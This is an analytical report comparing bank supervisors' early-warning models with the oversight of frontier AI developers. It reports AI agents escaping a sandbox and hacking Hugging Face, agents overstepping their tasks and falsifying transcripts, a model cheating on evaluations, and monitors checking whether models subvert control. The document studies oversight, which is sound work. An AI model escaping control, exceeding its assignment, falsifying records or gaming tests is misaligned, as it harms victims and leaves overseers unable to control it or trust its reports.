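| March 10 | Customers asked for another $100 billion | California closed the bank |

When the bank failed, its ratings for liquidity and market risk were still 2, which means satisfactory. Supervisors had been planning an informal enforcement action since August, but it was still in draft.

The watch list was right by the usual standard for early warning models, because it warned of a downgrade as of June and the downgrade came in August. But examiners had been discussing a downgrade since the previous autumn, so they learned little from the warning. They lowered the composite rating because of weak governance, not the bonds that surveillance staff had listed as a danger in June. They even counted the bonds in the bank's favour in the letter announcing the August ratings, on the grounds that most were safe government securities.

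The Federal Reserve concluded that its surveillance staff had identified, analysed and escalated the issues most relevant to the failure, but that it was "unclear how these assessments actually informed the supervisory process or outcomes". It also admitted that its surveillance had not considered a very fast run on deposits.

### Why the warnings changed so little

One reason is that supervisors thought they needed more proof. Staff interviewed for the Federal Reserve's review described pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. In late 2021 the new large-bank team considered a worse rating for governance but waited because the previous team had given the bank a 2 only a few months earlier.

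The new team was also focused on other problems. Staff told the Federal Reserve OIG that large-bank examiners tend to concentrate on how a bank manages risk and pay less attention to its financial results. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, many of them about governance and information technology. Six concerned liquidity and one concerned interest rates. The team had proposed a detailed review of interest rate risk but put other problems first, and the bank failed before the review, which was scheduled for May 2023, could take place.

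The right warnings are also easier to pick out afterwards. A San Francisco report from the first half of 2022 rated the bank's unrealised losses as only a medium risk. Rising rates had hurt many banks at once, and neither review counts how many other banks on the June lists survived, so the share of those warnings that were false alarms is unknown.

Still, acting in June would probably have been worthwhile, because most of the year's increase in interest rates was still to come. The Federal Reserve's main rate had gone from 0.25 to 1.75 percent by then, and it reached 4.5 percent by December. During 2022 the bank removed its hedges against rising rates because it expected rates to fall. A supervisor who took the June report seriously would have had good reason to object.

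### First Republic, where the warnings were weaker

First Republic Bank, in San Francisco, offered cheap home loans and other services to wealthy customers. The FDIC and the state of California supervised it. It failed on May 1, 2023, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $15.6 billion. According to the FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of First Republic Bank* (2023), by the accounting firm Cotton & Company, the bank's composite rating was 2 from 2018 until March 31, 2023, when the FDIC lowered it to 3. Depositors had started to run three weeks earlier. The FDIC lowered the rating to 5 on April 28, three days before the bank failed.

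The FDIC had a team assigned to the bank, which wrote a monitoring report each quarter. The FDIC also gave the bank a rating for large institutions, from A to E, based on how likely a bank is to fail under stress and how much a failure would cost the insurance fund. These tools showed that the bank exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk in the second, third and fourth quarters of 2022. Its managers decided to keep watching the problem instead of fixing it. In the third quarter, the FDIC described the bank's funding stress as moderate and increasing, and changed the outlook for its liquidity rating to negative.

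The rating stayed at 1. The team planned to discuss it during the annual review that started in late February 2023. An FDIC manager said there had been no urgency because a downgrade from 1 to 2 would not lead to enforcement action. Cotton concluded that liquidity and management should both have been rated 2 by the end of 2022, and that the FDIC should have formally asked the bank's board to deal with the interest rate problem.

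Even if the FDIC had done all this, First Republic would probably still have had a composite rating of 2. A model like SCOR, which depends mostly on bad loans and earnings, would probably not have flagged the bank either. Examiners gave it a 1 for asset quality and a 2 for earnings, because its borrowers were paying and it was making money.

At the end of 2022, First Republic had equity of $17.4 billion, and its loans and bonds were worth $27.5 billion less than their value in its accounts. Bonds made up only about $5.3 billion of that shortfall, and the rest came from home loans and other lending at low fixed rates. A screen for unrealised losses on securities, like the Federal Reserve's June 2022 report, would have picked up about a fifth of the total.

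The bank's stress tests did not prepare it for the run. In September 2022 it estimated how much money depositors might withdraw in five bad scenarios, including an earthquake. The table compares the largest estimate from any of the five with what actually happened from March 10, 2023:

| Time since the run began | Largest outflow in any scenario | Actual outflow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $20.5 billion | $27.7 billion |
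| 14 days | $21.5 billion | $103.6 billion |
| 30 days | $22.7 billion | $103.1 billion |

The one-day estimate was low but not absurd. The bigger mistake was to assume that the run would almost stop after the first day. In the first two weeks, the bank lost an amount equal to 59 percent of its year-end deposits. FDIC examiners had found the stress tests robust enough in 2022. Cotton notes in their defence that the bank survived outflows of more than $100 billion for a time.

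In a memo of March 9, the day before the run started, the FDIC called the bank's many uninsured deposits a notable risk but was reassured by the customers' loyalty. The average account was eight years old, and the average customer used nine of the bank's services. The FDIC's examination manual treats such ties as signs that a large deposit is stable, so its staff were following the guidance. The guidance was wrong about customers who were frightened by the news from Silicon Valley Bank and could move their money electronically.

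### Missing signals, ignored signals and slow data

Several things went wrong in 2023, and a better early warning model would have fixed only some of them.

Some of the banks' risks produced no warning signal, or a false one. BETR's suggested examination time for liquidity was 50 hours at a bank whose depositors could all leave at once. First Republic's losses on home loans did not affect its capital ratios, and both banks' supervisors assumed that loyal customers would stay. Better inputs would help, such as the uninsured share of deposits and the market value of loans as well as bonds. But modellers would have little evidence on how to weight them, because runs this fast had hardly ever happened.

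At Silicon Valley Bank, the more serious fault was that supervisors had the right warning and did not use it. Nine months before the bank failed, the June 2022 report identified it and the reason it was in danger. A more accurate model could have produced much the same warning, and supervisors might have failed to act on it for the same reasons. The FDIC's auditors had found a similar problem in 2002, when case managers marked only 5 of 27 correctly flagged banks for follow-up. Supervisors also had warnings about First Republic that they did not use, although these were milder.

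No model that uses quarterly Call Reports could have detected the runs on Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic in time. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew or tried to withdraw $142 billion of its $166 billion in deposits within two days. Call Reports take 60 days to become final, so the newest final figures were for December 2022 and had been ready for little more than a week. First Republic's run began on March 10, and the bank closed about a month before the March figures were due to become final.

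But a model can be useful without detecting a run. The conditions that made these banks vulnerable took years to develop, and quarterly reports recorded much of the buildup. Dixit's anomaly model, for instance, picked out Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed. Quarterly data can show which banks would be in danger if their depositors lost confidence, but not when that will happen. Supervisors therefore have to act on vulnerability alone, while the bank is still profitable and its managers can point out that nothing has gone wrong.

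### What has changed since 2023

Later in 2023 the Federal Reserve added automatic increases to the BETR models for liquidity, investment securities and capital. It also promised the Federal Reserve OIG that by the end of 2024 it would review how it supervises regional banks, and said this might mean giving up BETR for some or all of them. The 2025 review covered only community banks, so it does not show whether any regional banks were taken off BETR. The Federal Reserve still lists the 2019 letter among its surveillance policies.

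The Federal Reserve meant to rebuild each model every three years, but by early 2025 it had yet to rebuild many of them. It planned to finish rebuilding all six financial models, and some of the others, by 2026. It also told the Federal Reserve OIG that new examiners would get compulsory training on BETR by mid-2026. Experienced examiners would get it by the end of the year and repeat it every two years. The training is to cover the models' limitations.

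To address the signals that nobody had used, the Federal Reserve also said that by the end of 2024 it would use surveillance results in examination planning and in the meetings where staff decide ratings, especially for banks on its high-risk lists. The FDIC OIG went further and recommended that the FDIC consider guidance requiring specific action when a bank repeatedly exceeds its own risk limits and does nothing about it. It also suggested triggers for action based on measures other than capital, because First Republic had met its capital requirements throughout. The FDIC agreed to all the recommendations. Fixed triggers make warnings harder to ignore, but they also force supervisors to act on false alarms.

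Since September 2026, more small banks have qualified for the 18-month gap between examinations, so supervisors depend more on off-site monitoring. Both failed banks were far too large to qualify, so this change would not have affected them.

Under the May 2026 proposal to revise CAMELS, weak risk management would generally justify a management rating of 3 only if it creates material financial risk. In August 2022, management was the only component that examiners at Silicon Valley Bank rated 3, and they had not connected the bank's poor governance to its bonds. Under the proposed wording, they might have had to leave the bank at 2. Or they might have looked for a financial risk to justify the 3, and they would have found one in the June surveillance report.

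## What AI developers report now, and who rates them

Supervisors could follow the growing losses at Silicon Valley Bank because the law required every bank to report the same figures every quarter. No law requires frontier AI developers to do this. In late 2026, anyone monitoring them between reviews has to rely on confidential filings to state and European officials, outside tests of particular models, and the companies' accounts of themselves.

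### What California requires

The first American reporting duties of this kind come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers of models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers have to:

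- publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days
- publish a report with each new frontier model, which summarises their risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose
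- tell the same office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

The internal-use summary comes closest to a Call Report. It covers something outsiders can't see, since developers often use a model themselves long before releasing it. But the law doesn't list any figures the summary must contain, and two developers can file on different dates. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

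Capital as a share of assets means much the same thing at every bank, but under SB 53 each developer writes its own framework, including its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The state can fine a developer for breaking its framework. A developer with strict rules could therefore break them while a more careless one complies with its looser rules.

The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports, but the law doesn't require it to check them against anything. A July 2025 draft, described in another analysis for the California State Assembly, would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to 0.2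 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

The incident reports and internal-use summaries that the state collects are exempt from its public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an annual report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so nobody outside the government could use it to compare two companies.

### Incidents that don't count

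SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An incident is critical if it causes harm of that kind, or if loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that training produces) injures or kills someone. It is also critical if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it.

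These definitions leave out a lot. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. A developer can dispute whether an incident "materially" increased the risk of a catastrophe, so the clause on deception may not apply either, though it might seem to fit.

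A bank has to report late loans whether or not it is in danger. SB 53 mostly requires reports after something terrible has happened, so a supervisor would learn very little from them about the small failures that might come first.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state had subpoenaed the company in September. No court has ruled on the allegation, and in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* the company says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. If the numbers are right, anyone relying on public disclosures would have missed about two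 thirds of the incidents.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the July attack, but a monitoring requirement would not by itself make developers report incidents.

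### New York and the European Union

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than California allows. They will report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already examines and rates banks. The office is also supposed to publish an annual report.

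The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes further than either state's law and gives officials more power to check what developers report. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

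The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets out the details. Signatories have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. They also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. They have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

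Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act but can show that it does in another way, so its reports may differ from those of signatories.

The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, and it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. These powers under the Act began only in August 2026, so they have hardly any track record. Developers send their reports to the AI Office in confidence, though they may have to publish summaries of some.

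### The quarterly report that never started

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have given the United States something like a Call Report for AI. The rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, would have applied to American companies that were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, had acquired a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months.

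The process would have gone like this:

1. The company notifies the bureau each quarter of these activities, by a fixed date about two weeks after the quarter ends.
2. The bureau sends it questions about its training, its cybersecurity, who holds the model weights and how the company protects them, and the results of its safety tests.
3. The company answers within 30 days.
4. If the bureau asks for clarification, the company has seven more days.

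The proposal would have required every large developer to answer one federal agency's questions on the same schedule. The answers still wouldn't have been equivalent to a Call Report. A test result means little unless the reader knows how the company ran the test, and the proposal didn't prescribe a common set of tests or provide for anyone to visit the company and check.

The proposal relied on an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

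### Measuring the models

Some outsiders test models repeatedly, which produces something closer to a statistical series. The best-known series is the *time horizon* published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt them and fits a logit, the same kind of regression bank supervisors use, to estimate how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

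With an invented slope of 0.7, the formula for a model with a horizon of four hours would be:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7 × log₂(4 / task length in hours)))

The model would complete a one-hour task about 80 percent of the time and an eight-hour task about 33 percent of the time.

METR uses the same set of tasks for every company's models, so anyone can compare the results. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a time horizon of 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. By May, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because it considers longer estimates unreliable with its current tasks. The Call Report has no such upper limit on the values banks can report.

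The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. In September 2026, it reported on a version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In a full simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A supervisor could use a comparison like that, but the institute has no fixed timetable like the Call Report's. It often gets access to models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

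METR's horizons and the institute's tests measure one version of one model rather than the company, which may be using a stronger one internally. They also give little information about whether the company monitors its models properly.

Anthropic does publish a figure about its internal work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that its model Claude "led" less than 1 percent of its AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August, under human supervision. Such a rapid change could matter a lot to a supervisor, because the company may be losing track of what the model does. But Anthropic chose the definition, supplied the data and used its own models to do the rating.

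In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That can't be converted into a percentage of work led, so the two companies' measures can't be compared directly.

### Grades, risk reports and audits

AI developers also receive periodic ratings, mostly from private organisations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades each company from A to F on subjects such as risk assessment and governance, using evidence mostly from public sources and a questionnaire. The first three editions came out in December 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. Anthropic had the best overall grade each time, but never higher than a C+.

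This looks a bit like CAMELS, but the panel can't inspect anything, so a company that discloses more gives it more to praise or criticise. The number of indicators also went from 42 to 33 to 35 over the three editions, which makes a change in a company's grade harder to interpret. A regulator could hardly adopt the institute's grades, because the institute also campaigns, though that doesn't make the grades wrong.

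Developers also assess their own models. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, in which the company argues that the risks from its models are acceptable or explains where they are not. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR has reviewed several of these reports over the past year. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report.

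These reviews are better than none, but they are the exception. Kumari finds in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the safety testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still stays inside the companies.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, passed in 2026, is the first US law to require third-party AI safety audits, according to KTVU. The annual audits start in 2028, so there are no results yet. Until then, outside evaluators see only what developers agree to show them.

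### The evaluators Anthropic let in

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Before this, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

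Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, but METR can then say publicly that it disagrees.

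Other evaluators get less. Anthropic has three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator on the top one. Evaluators on the middle level don't need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is on the lowest level, where it gets less information and does need approval.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks, although Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company concedes the parallel isn't perfect. The parallel is weakest on power, because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR, which can't order the company to change anything. METR can publish, which bank examiners generally can't, and that may give it some influence over a company worried about its reputation.

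Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that they will spend most of their time keeping up with what the company produces. The Federal Reserve's supervision of Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 took the hours of about a dozen full-time staff, which suggests that six is a small team for a company this complicated.

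### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI named its first four evaluators on November 16, and their assignments are much more specific. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the details:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Announced length |
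|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, six people |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Not given |

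Apollo's assignment, for example, is to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Most safety reports do not give readers claims this definite to check.

But researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this is not the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

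Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish something it learned from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

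OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list. The September promise has therefore been only partly kept at OpenAI and largely kept at Anthropic, at least for METR. OpenAI's evaluators had not yet reported when it announced the programme.

METR might be the nearest thing to a common examiner because it works at both companies, but its assignments there differ. Clubic reports that METR's Anthropic team works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This separation protects secrets but makes it harder to judge one company by what METR has seen at the other.

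The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the developers, and no payment that depends on the findings. It also recommends having several organisations in each company, so that readers can see where they disagree. The conditions are sensible, but nobody can enforce them. Both companies also signed the White House accord of September 2026, which includes a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators, but that is voluntary too.

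### Compared with the Call Report

| Source | Common definitions | Fixed dates | Legal duty | Outside verification | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call Report | Yes | Every quarter | Yes | Bank examiners | Decades |
| SB 53 incident reports | For incidents, not for measurements | No, within 15 days | Yes | State review, no audit | Since 2026 |
| SB 53 internal-use summaries | No | Every three months, unless the developer chooses another schedule | Yes | None required | Since 2026 |
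| RAISE Act incident reports | For incidents, not for measurements | No, within 72 hours | From 2027 | New state office | None yet |
| EU model reports | Common outline for signatories of the code | At least every six months for top models, with exceptions | The Act is binding, the code voluntary | The Commission can test models | Since 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal | Common questions, no common tests | Every quarter | Never took effect | Follow-up questions only | None |
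| METR time horizons | Yes, with revisions | No | No | METR does the tests | Models since 2019 |
| UK cyber tests | Shared tasks, which change | No | No | The institute does the tests | Since 2023 |
| Anthropic's research index | For one company | No | No | None | Since February 2026 |
| AI Safety Index | Yes, but the indicators change | No | No | Expert panel, without inspections | Since 2024 |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | For one company | Every three to six months | No | Reviews by METR and SecureBio | About a year |
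| Illinois audits | No results yet | Every year | From 2028 | Outside auditors | None yet |
| Embedded evaluators | No, each company sets terms | No | No | Yes, within agreed limits | Since October 2026 |

Legally required disclosures contain few comparable numbers, which come instead from organizations with no legal right to demand them. A supervisor could start to fix this with existing tests, for example by requiring every developer to give METR or the UK institute its strongest internal model each quarter. The results would still be a better measure of a developer's models than of the developer itself.

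### No official rating

No government rates AI developers the way bank supervisors rate banks. California collects reports from developers but doesn't grade them. The European Commission can find that a developer has broken the rules, but such a finding doesn't rate all developers on a common scale. New York's office will start with a legal mandate and will be part of a bank supervisor, so a rating may be most likely to develop there, but for now its job is to receive reports and publish its own. The AI Safety Index is the closest thing to a rating, but it has no official standing.

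Banks already had official ratings when SEER and SCOR were introduced to predict them, but metrics for AI developers are appearing before there is any official judgment to supplement.

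## Whether a warning model could work for AI developers

Most people who want governments to supervise AI developers like banks are asking for examiners rather than statistical models. Amodei cited banking as a precedent in September 2026, when he committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators. Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes endorses the comparison in an opinion piece published in Arabic as *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*. He wants Congress to set up an agency whose supervisors would work inside each frontier laboratory from the first stages of a model's design.

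The idea predates this year's incidents. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggested that some regulators might be permanently based in developers' offices. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes two Wharton School professors who consider bank supervision the best framework for the most advanced laboratories. Others would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers under federal supervision. According to Lawfare, Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of its DeepMind laboratory, back a version of this, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another.

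### The case for continuous monitoring

The most common argument is that AI changes too fast for an annual review. Bennett argues in an essay on "dedicated continuous supervision" that periodic inspections and standard reports alone can't keep up with complex, fast-moving, high-stakes industries. Mehta (2026) adds in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that AI capabilities move in cycles of weeks to a few quarters, while bank credit moves over years. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research that Claude leads jumped within six months, a change that an annual rating could have missed.

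This is a good argument for watching developers continuously, but not necessarily for using a statistical model to do it. Bennett is sceptical of relying on standard reports, which are the only input to a model like SCOR.

Metrics could also help a limited number of reviewers decide what to examine. The evidence for this comes more from banking than from the AI proposals, although Mehta wants a government coordinator to sort developers' reports by severity and send them to specialist groups. METR's six people at Anthropic can't read everything the company's models do, so a flag that picked out the hundred runs most in need of review would help them a lot.

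The last argument is that people find a fixed rule harder to dismiss than a colleague's concern. Mehta points out that people can discover a risk and still not act on it, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. Mehta's system would automatically require stronger safeguards as risk scores rise.

Other supporters of supervision want supervisors to have discretion. A fixed rule would prevent companies from persuading a supervisor to be more lenient, but the supervisor also couldn't adapt it to the circumstances. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as a combination of information gathering and discretion. The full paper behind it, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, concedes that supervisors sometimes use their power with little accountability. Mehta proposes a compromise for industry-wide safeguards, in which the coordinator would have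 to respond publicly to a published indicator but could still decide what to do.

### Metrics without a track record

Mehta's system comes closest to an early warning model for AI developers. It covers the models that companies use internally and scores each one on three metrics. Two of them have simple formulas:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

weighted red-team hours = sum over testers of (hours × independence × access)

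Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used systems. The third metric, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model follows its rules during long tasks and under hostile prompts. A red team is a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses.

Suppose a company's own staff test a model for 1,000 hours with full access (weight 1) and have an independence weight of 0.3. They contribute 300 weighted hours. Fully independent outsiders who spend 500 hours with only the public interface (weight 0.2) contribute 100. The access weights are Mehta's placeholders, and the independence weights are invented for this example. The paper includes no experiments, so its metrics are at the stage of the FDIC's CAEL system, whose weights were chosen by judgment.

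The Hugging Face attack shows how much those choices matter. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI was running in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it off the internet. Until it got out, its reach score would have been close to zero, and its compute at risk would have been too, because the formula multiplies the scores together. Mehta saw this problem and set a minimum reach score for the most capable models, but the results for those that are well isolated then depend on the size of that minimum.

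### Ten developers and 177 years

Collier and colleagues had 7,162 downgrades among 126,505 examinations with which to test SCOR. There are perhaps ten frontier developers. If a supervisor rated each of them once a year and downgraded them at the same rate as banks, the arithmetic would be:

10 ratings a year × 5.66 percent = 0.566 downgrades a year

100 downgrades ÷ 0.566 = about 177 years

Cole and Gunther thought that a model of bank failure typically needs 50 to 100 failures. Collecting even 50 downgrades would take 88 years. At the higher rate of 16 percent that followed the bank reports of 1986, collecting 100 would take 62 years. Rating the companies every quarter wouldn't help much, since four ratings of the same company in a year are not four separate cases.

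The best reply is to use a smaller unit than the developer, since each developer has several models, many deployments and an enormous number of runs. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs after the Hugging Face attack. METR keeps a public list of incidents in which AI agents overstepped, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts the total at 44.

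Estimating a logit model requires both incidents and cases where nothing went wrong, and only the developers have records of the latter. The cases also have to be reasonably independent. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they shared tools and instructions, so they are much closer to one case than to 700.

A warning model that predicts which runs will go wrong, rather than which companies will, could be very accurate and still give no warning of a company with poor security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulation should cover a developer's activities as a whole, including things that aren't properties of any AI model, such as watching for sabotage by insiders.

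Screens avoid the problem because nobody has to estimate anything, though with so few cases nobody could check them either.

A supervisor of AI developers would also have less need for a model to choose among companies. SCOR helped the FDIC decide which of about 8,500 institutions to look at first. A supervisor with ten developers could look at all of them every quarter and would mainly need help deciding what to look at inside each one, which is closer to what the Federal Reserve uses BETR for.

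### Choosing something to predict

Bank models predict a rating or a failure, and AI developers have no equivalent of either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation was far less developed on measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors than on overriding state laws.

Bankruptcy would not work as the outcome for an AI warning model to predict. A bank fails when its own money runs out, but an AI developer could cause a disaster while making record profits. Catastrophes would not work either, because a model can't be fitted to events that haven't happened.

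A supervisor could instead predict something less serious and more common, as Jagtiani and colleagues did with capital shortages. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each incident on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and on deception. It counts 25 incidents with elements of both, and 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. The supervisor might predict whether a developer will have an incident above a set score within the next three months.

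A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a model trained on reported incidents could flag the more careful company, which would reward companies for not looking. Outside investigators would help, and METR wants them to lead or review the investigations of the worst cases. Reports from victims would also help. For example, Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible.

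The other possibility is to create a rating first. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot assessment of the risk that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating outside the companies' control. If METR or a government body repeated the assessment on a schedule and gave grades, those grades would be something like a CAMELS rating for a model to predict. But the first few years would produce far too few grades to estimate a model.

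### When the measurement depends on the scoring

BestBank's late-payment figures came from the company that ran its credit cards. An AI developer also produces most of the data about itself, and its models can influence the results.

METR (2026) ran into this in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which for METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

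| Treatment of detected cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a supervisor had set a screen at 40 hours, the model would have passed under the standard method and failed under the other two, so the company and the supervisor would have argued about which scoring rules to use.

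When the metric broke down, METR relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged from these that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

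The records of what a model did can also be wrong, because the model can sometimes falsify them, whereas a bank's borrowers can't edit its Call Report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems.

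Even an accurate count of incidents would be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. In SCOR, fewer late loans always improve a bank's score, but nobody knows whether fewer incidents should improve or worsen an AI developer's score.

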